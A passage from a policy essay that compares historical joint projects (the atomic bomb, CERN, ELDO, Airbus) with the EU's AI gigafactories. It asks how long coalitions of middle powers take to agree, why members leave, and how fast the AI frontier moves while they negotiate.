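The Dutch interviews raise doubts about both positions. Leicht's threat would be hard to carry out against a state that can retaliate in so many ways. The Dutch left their leverage unspoken, much as Brookings advises, but the American officials did not mention it among their reasons for waiting.

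Allies could instead bargain before there is a dispute. ASML might promise machines to the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, on condition that Nvidia reserves some of those chips for allied buyers. Washington could still block those exports, but doing so would hurt Nvidia's own chip supply, without any government having to make a threat.

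## How long joint projects take and why members leave

Allies have to agree on terms and then keep their most important members, whether they pool their resources or divide the work. Five joint projects give some idea of how long this takes: Anglo-American work on the atomic bomb, the physics laboratory CERN, the European rocket organisation ELDO, the aircraft maker Airbus and the EU's AI gigafactories. The table shows the time elapsed since the first serious proposal for a joint project.

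| Project | Proposal | Agreement | First working result | Months to agreement | Months to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | October 1941 | August 1943 | July 1945 | 22 | 45 |
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | August 1957 | 43 | 92 |
| ELDO | January 1961 | March 1962 | None; abandoned in 1973 | 14 | – |
| Airbus | October 1966 | May 1969, after an earlier agreement broke down | October 1972 | 31 | 72 |
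| AI gigafactories | February 2025 | July 2026 | Planned for mid-2028 | 18 | about 40 |

Some of these dates are debatable, and five well-known projects are not a random sample. Still, even the fastest project took almost four years to produce anything, and that was during a world war. ELDO's members signed soonest but never put a satellite into orbit, so a quick agreement is not necessarily a good sign.

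### Britain, America and the bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. That September a British mission took military secrets to Washington without asking for anything specific in return, and its members discussed the uranium research with American colleagues. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb could be built, possibly by the end of 1943. Its report helped persuade President Roosevelt to back the work seriously.

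Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill in October 1941 to suggest that the two countries coordinate their atomic bomb research or even run it jointly. Britain was ahead at the time. Its officials doubted that the Americans could keep a secret, and they preferred exchanging information to merging. By the following summer the United States had overtaken Britain. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and recommended a merger.

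By then the Americans hardly needed one. In January 1943 they restricted the exchange to information that the recipient could use in the current war. Britain was not building the large plants that a bomb required, so the rule excluded it from most of the project. The United States was paying for nearly all the work, and American officials suspected that Britain wanted the results for its post-war industry. They also worried about a British agreement to share weapons technology with the Soviet Union.

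Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. They agreed that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the cooperation. British scientists began arriving within months. About two dozen worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, including Klaus Fuchs, who was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

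The first test of the bomb took place 23 months after the agreement. Britain formally consented to the bomb's use against Japan that same month, so it had a nominal say in the most important decision, though it is hard to imagine Britain refusing.

Roosevelt and Churchill had also initialled a paper in September 1944 that promised full collaboration after the war. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, Churchill lost office in July, and American officials could not find their copy of the paper. President Truman signed a vaguer declaration in favour of cooperation that November. Early in 1946 a Soviet spy ring in Canada became public, and in August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with any foreign country. Congress had passed it largely unaware that the Quebec Agreement existed.

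Britain gave up its veto over the bomb's use in 1948, tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained access to American designs only in 1958. Scientists who had come home from Los Alamos helped greatly with the British bomb because they could still use what they already knew, even though the McMahon Act could block new information from the United States.

The war did surprisingly little to speed up the bargaining. The two close allies still needed 22 months to agree, and Britain got worse terms than it could probably have had at the start. Middle powers that hope to trade their data or researchers for a share in American AI may face the same problem, because their offer loses value as the United States learns to do without it. Having one dominant member sped up the work, but it also let that member's legislature end the partnership by itself. The two leaders' agreement, which was kept secret from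 Congress, did little to protect the partnership.

### Three European projects

CERN's founders had no deadline and no military secrets. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi put a supporting resolution to UNESCO in June 1950. Seifert, whose essay on CERN's origins draws on about 20 hours of research and some admitted guesswork, argues that the US government saw the laboratory as a way to bring West Germany back into Europe and slow French work on nuclear weapons. If that is right, CERN benefited because its success suited the strongest outside power, an advantage that a frontier model built by middle powers would not have.

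In February 1952, eleven countries signed an interim agreement to create CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. This let scientists start designing machines and choose between Danish, Dutch, French and Swiss sites while governments were still drafting the permanent treaty. Each member has one vote and pays roughly in proportion to its national income, and no state is in charge. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later returned. CERN carried on because the other members could cover the missing money. It is the best evidence that shared control can last, but it took nearly eight years to switch on its first accelerator. That wait mattered less than it would in AI, because an accelerator that arrives two years late is still worth having.

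ELDO began with a missile, Blue Streak, that Britain had cancelled in 1960 and wanted to reuse as the first stage of a European rocket. France would build the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites. This division probably made the agreement easier to sign, since every large member got its own part of the work. But each government managed its own contracts, and ELDO's secretariat could not overrule them. Blue Streak flew well from 1964, but every attempt to reach orbit with the complete rocket failed.

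Britain had agreed to pay about 39 per cent of the costs. A new government negotiated this down to 27 per cent in 1966, and two years later it announced it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments. France then led a successor, Ariane, paying more than 60 per cent of the cost and having its own space agency manage the work. Ariane reached orbit in December 1979, about six and a half years after governments approved it. Much of the expertise was the same, so the change of management probably helped.

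Airbus survived the departure of Britain, one of its three founding countries. British, French and West German companies asked their governments for money in October 1966, and the three governments agreed in September 1967 that France would lead on the airframe and Britain's Rolls-Royce would supply the engines. In March 1968 Lockheed, an American aircraft maker, placed a large order with Rolls-Royce for a different engine, and Rolls-Royce lost interest in the European one. The partners redesigned the aircraft to be smaller, which let it use American engines, and Britain left in April 1969.

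France and West Germany signed without Britain seven weeks later. Hawker Siddeley, the British company that was designing the wings, stayed on as a contractor and invested its own money. The aircraft flew in October 1972 and entered service in 1974, and Britain rejoined in 1979 with a fifth of the shares. Two determined governments were enough to keep the project going, though they were lucky that a private company wanted to supply the wings, which they could not easily replace.

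### The gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI" when she announced them. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a €20 billion fund would support four sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The gigafactories resemble CERN only slightly, because CERN's members jointly own and run one laboratory, whereas industry-led consortia will build and operate the gigafactories and governments will buy computing time from them.

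The Commission proposed the necessary regulation in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the member states reached a common position in December and adopted the regulation in January 2026. In a note, the Council of the European Union (2025) blamed the "intensity and length of negotiations" for a delay that would leave states less time to find their share of the money. The final vote took one day and nobody opposed the regulation. But ten states, including France, Germany and Poland, attached a complaint, printed with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), that they were to make binding commitments within weeks and the Commission had not yet shown them drafts of the agreements.

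The Commission had hoped to invite bids for AI gigafactories by the end of 2025, as TelcoTitans' *EC’s AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported. The tender opened on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, having received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids alone is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts tend to wait until the last days.

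The deadlines for both lots of the AI gigafactory tender have been extended. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives a new deadline of 4 February 2027 for the first lot, so that member states can complete their budget procedures and commit their money. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the second lot's deadline was extended again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time.

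The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the sites should begin operating within 18 months of being chosen, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. A site chosen in February 2027 that took the full 18 months would open in August 2028, three and a half years after the announcement.

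DW (2026) reported that public funding now comes to at most €10 billion, with private investors expected to add €20 billion. Brookings concludes that the public commitment has shrunk since the announcement, but the €10 billion is not quite comparable with the original €20 billion fund, which was meant to combine EU money with other partners' investments.

The bigger weakness is that little of the money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. That would make €2 billion, a fifth of the public share and a fifteenth of the €30 billion headline figure. Most of the rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on.

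The plan has grown to as many as seven sites, four with at least 75,000 chips and three with at least 100,000. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still come from America. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders obtain them.

### How far the frontier moves in 18 months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise about 21 points during an 18-month negotiation. That is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, which scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scores 150.

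With the gigafactories, for example, the frontier moved about 20 points before anyone could submit a bid. When von der Leyen announced them, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the index, 142.7. By the day the tender opened, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 162.5. Progress has since sped up. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed those two models at the top of the index, and Epoch's newsletter that month gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

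At 14 points a year, the frontier would advance 16 points in the time ELDO's members took to sign, 26 in the time Britain and the United States took to reach the Quebec Agreement, and 50 in the time CERN's founders took to agree on their convention. These would be large gaps for a middle power to close. France's Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scores 142.5, about the same as o1, which came out 16 months earlier.

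A budget fixed at the start of the talks also loses value. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues assume, the price of the leading cluster rises 2.6-fold in 18 months, so money that could buy one at the start of 18-month talks would buy 38 per cent of one at the end. The EU's minimum for a large site is 100,000 chips, about the same as in February 2025, though today's chips are faster. A coalition could keep its goal from falling behind by defining it as a share of the leading cluster's computing power, for example half, but its parliaments would then have to approve a cost they could not know in advance.

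The 21 points measure how far the target moves, but a coalition need not fall behind by that much. A project that starts late can use newer published methods and begin with a better open-weight model. But it loses its place in the queue for chips and the experience its team would have gained in the meantime. The delay matters most to a project that has to reach the frontier. Such a project may need to raise much more money, or its members may no longer think it worthwhile.

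### Why members delay or leave

Some alliances have lasted far longer than an AI project needs to produce its first model. The Triple Alliance lasted 33 years and the Warsaw Pact 36. But a treaty is easy to keep while nobody has to act on it. Leeds, Long and Mitchell found in 2000 that states honoured their alliance commitments in about three-quarters of the wars between 1816 and 1944 that called for them. In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the record to 2003 and put the rate at 66 per cent before 1945 and only 22 per cent since. Part of the fall may be due to deterrence, since an enemy is more likely to attack a state whose allies look unreliable. Members of a joint AI project have to act on their commitment every year, by paying their share.

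Leeds and Savun found in 2007 that states were more likely to break an alliance early after a member's power or political system had changed, or after a member had formed a new alliance with an outsider. James Morrow's study, described at the start, found that alliances between unequal partners last longer. That is encouraging for a coalition led by the United States and less so for one of middle powers, although the atomic partnership was very unequal and still did not last.

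Members of joint projects also quarrel over who gets the work. Brookings reports that EU states are still competing over where the computers will go, whose company will lead and who will pay. The gigafactory programme partly avoids this argument by spreading the sites over at least seven countries. This should make agreement easier, but it leaves Europe with several medium-sized centres under different owners. A single large training run across these sites would need every owner's consent.

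When a decision must be unanimous, any government can hold out for a better deal. Suppose each of 27 governments has an independent 97 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all accept is 44 per cent (0.97²⁷), compared with 91 per cent for three governments. Real governments trade favours, which improves the odds but takes time. The gigafactory regulation needed only a qualified majority, but the EU's next long-term budget, which has to pay for most of the public share, needs every member's consent.

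Elections are another risk, because projects take about as long as a parliamentary term. A country that votes every four years has an 88 per cent chance of voting during a project's first 42 months. A coalition of ten such countries should expect eight or nine elections in that time. One Spanish bidder for a gigafactory is a consortium that includes the national government, and the opposition People's Party won a general election shortly before bids were due. The next government may well keep the bid, even though its rivals planned it.

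Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found in 2009 that autocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a leader with different supporters came to power, but democracies did not. Yet Britain, a democracy, turned against ELDO and Airbus. Voters and officials may be more willing to drop an expensive aircraft than a defence treaty.

Outside offers can also draw members away. Lockheed's order gave Rolls-Royce a better opportunity than Airbus, though Lockheed was not trying to break up Airbus. Leicht expects Washington to make such offers deliberately to draw members away. They would be hardest to resist in the project's early years, when it has cost a great deal but has not yet produced a model.

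### What can keep members in

Leicht's main remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way that a departing member can't undo. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country's share of a joint model would be worth 20, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success, and the country's total contribution is 12. Staying is worth 14 − 12 = 2 on average, so the country leaves if Washington offers it a deal worth 5 to do so. If it has already paid 8 and can't get this back, staying costs only another 4 and is worth 14 − 4 = 10 on average, so it refuses the offer.

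The same deposit makes joining less attractive. A country that expects the American offer will compare 5 with 2 at the beginning and never sign. Prepayment therefore works best for countries that have already decided they want the project and fear changing their minds later. It also works better for money than for other contributions. A member can transfer cash to a joint account, but it could still seize chips on its own soil, and its researchers can resign.

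The threat of penalties has kept a country in a joint project at least once, but that project lost a great deal of money. The 1962 treaty between Britain and France to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had no exit clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project two years later, its lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages, so Britain stayed. The same government was later able to leave Airbus, which became a success, because it had signed only a memorandum. An AI coalition that wants strict penalties should probably also set fixed dates at which the members can jointly end the project.

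Matching rules deal with an earlier problem, in which each government waits for the others to pay. Under the European Union's gigafactory regulation, other members must at least match any additional EU money for the sites. This assures each side that it will not pay alone, but a delay in national budgets also holds up the EU's share. The promise to buy computing time protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens, but investors have to build first and trust that they will eventually be paid from a budget nobody has agreed yet.

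A small founding group is perhaps the most useful of these remedies. It needs fewer signatures, and two governments can be enough if they are prepared to pay, as they were with Airbus. Leicht would charge latecomers more, which would give undecided countries a reason to join early. However, his three founders (the EU, Canada and Australia) include 29 national governments, and all of them would have to agree if the EU required unanimity among its members. A small group of willing states could sign their own treaty instead, as CERN's founders did, but they would have fewer taxpayers to share the cost.

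CERN's interim agreement is also worth copying because it let technical work begin two and a half years before the permanent treaty came into force. An AI coalition could use a similar agreement to hire a small team and reserve chips while diplomats negotiated voting rights. Given how fast frontier AI advances, this may save more time than any improvement to the final treaty.

### What the agreements of 2026 have delivered

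Mark Carney's call in January for middle powers to work together won a standing ovation at Davos, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. The following month Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, with a joint declaration of intent to cooperate on AI, including computing power, research and talent. Such a declaration does not oblige either government to spend anything. The alliance seems to have produced no jointly owned computer or jointly trained model so far. The year's most substantial Canadian-German AI project is still the partnership between Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and its announced financing came from a company.

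Britain has promised less. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that it would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that nobody should see this as weakening the relationship with the United States. The findings of Britain's AI Security Institute are useful to allies that cannot test leading models themselves, but they are one country's work, which others may read. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada go further and put AI to practical use together, because both have struggled to do so alone.

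The EU's gigafactory programme is further along than either. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that eighteen member states have signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly. The programme has a tender with some funding but has not yet awarded a contract. The declarations that the United States has organised, including Pax Silica, have more signatories but also do not create a shared AI capability.

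European governments can move faster when they are frightened enough. In 2025 they adopted SAFE, a €150 billion programme of loans for buying weapons, ten weeks after the Commission proposed it. They used an emergency procedure that required only a qualified majority. Canada later became the first country outside the EU to join, while Britain's talks broke down over the entry fee. Lending states money to buy their own weapons is much simpler than running an AI developer together, but SAFE shows that the gigafactories are slow partly because governments choose to move slowly.

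It is too early to dismiss the newest agreements for having produced nothing. The Canadian-German alliance is ten months old, and ELDO's members took 14 months just to sign their convention. At 14 months, the alliance should at least have a budget and an order for chips. The frontier will have moved another five points by then on current trends.
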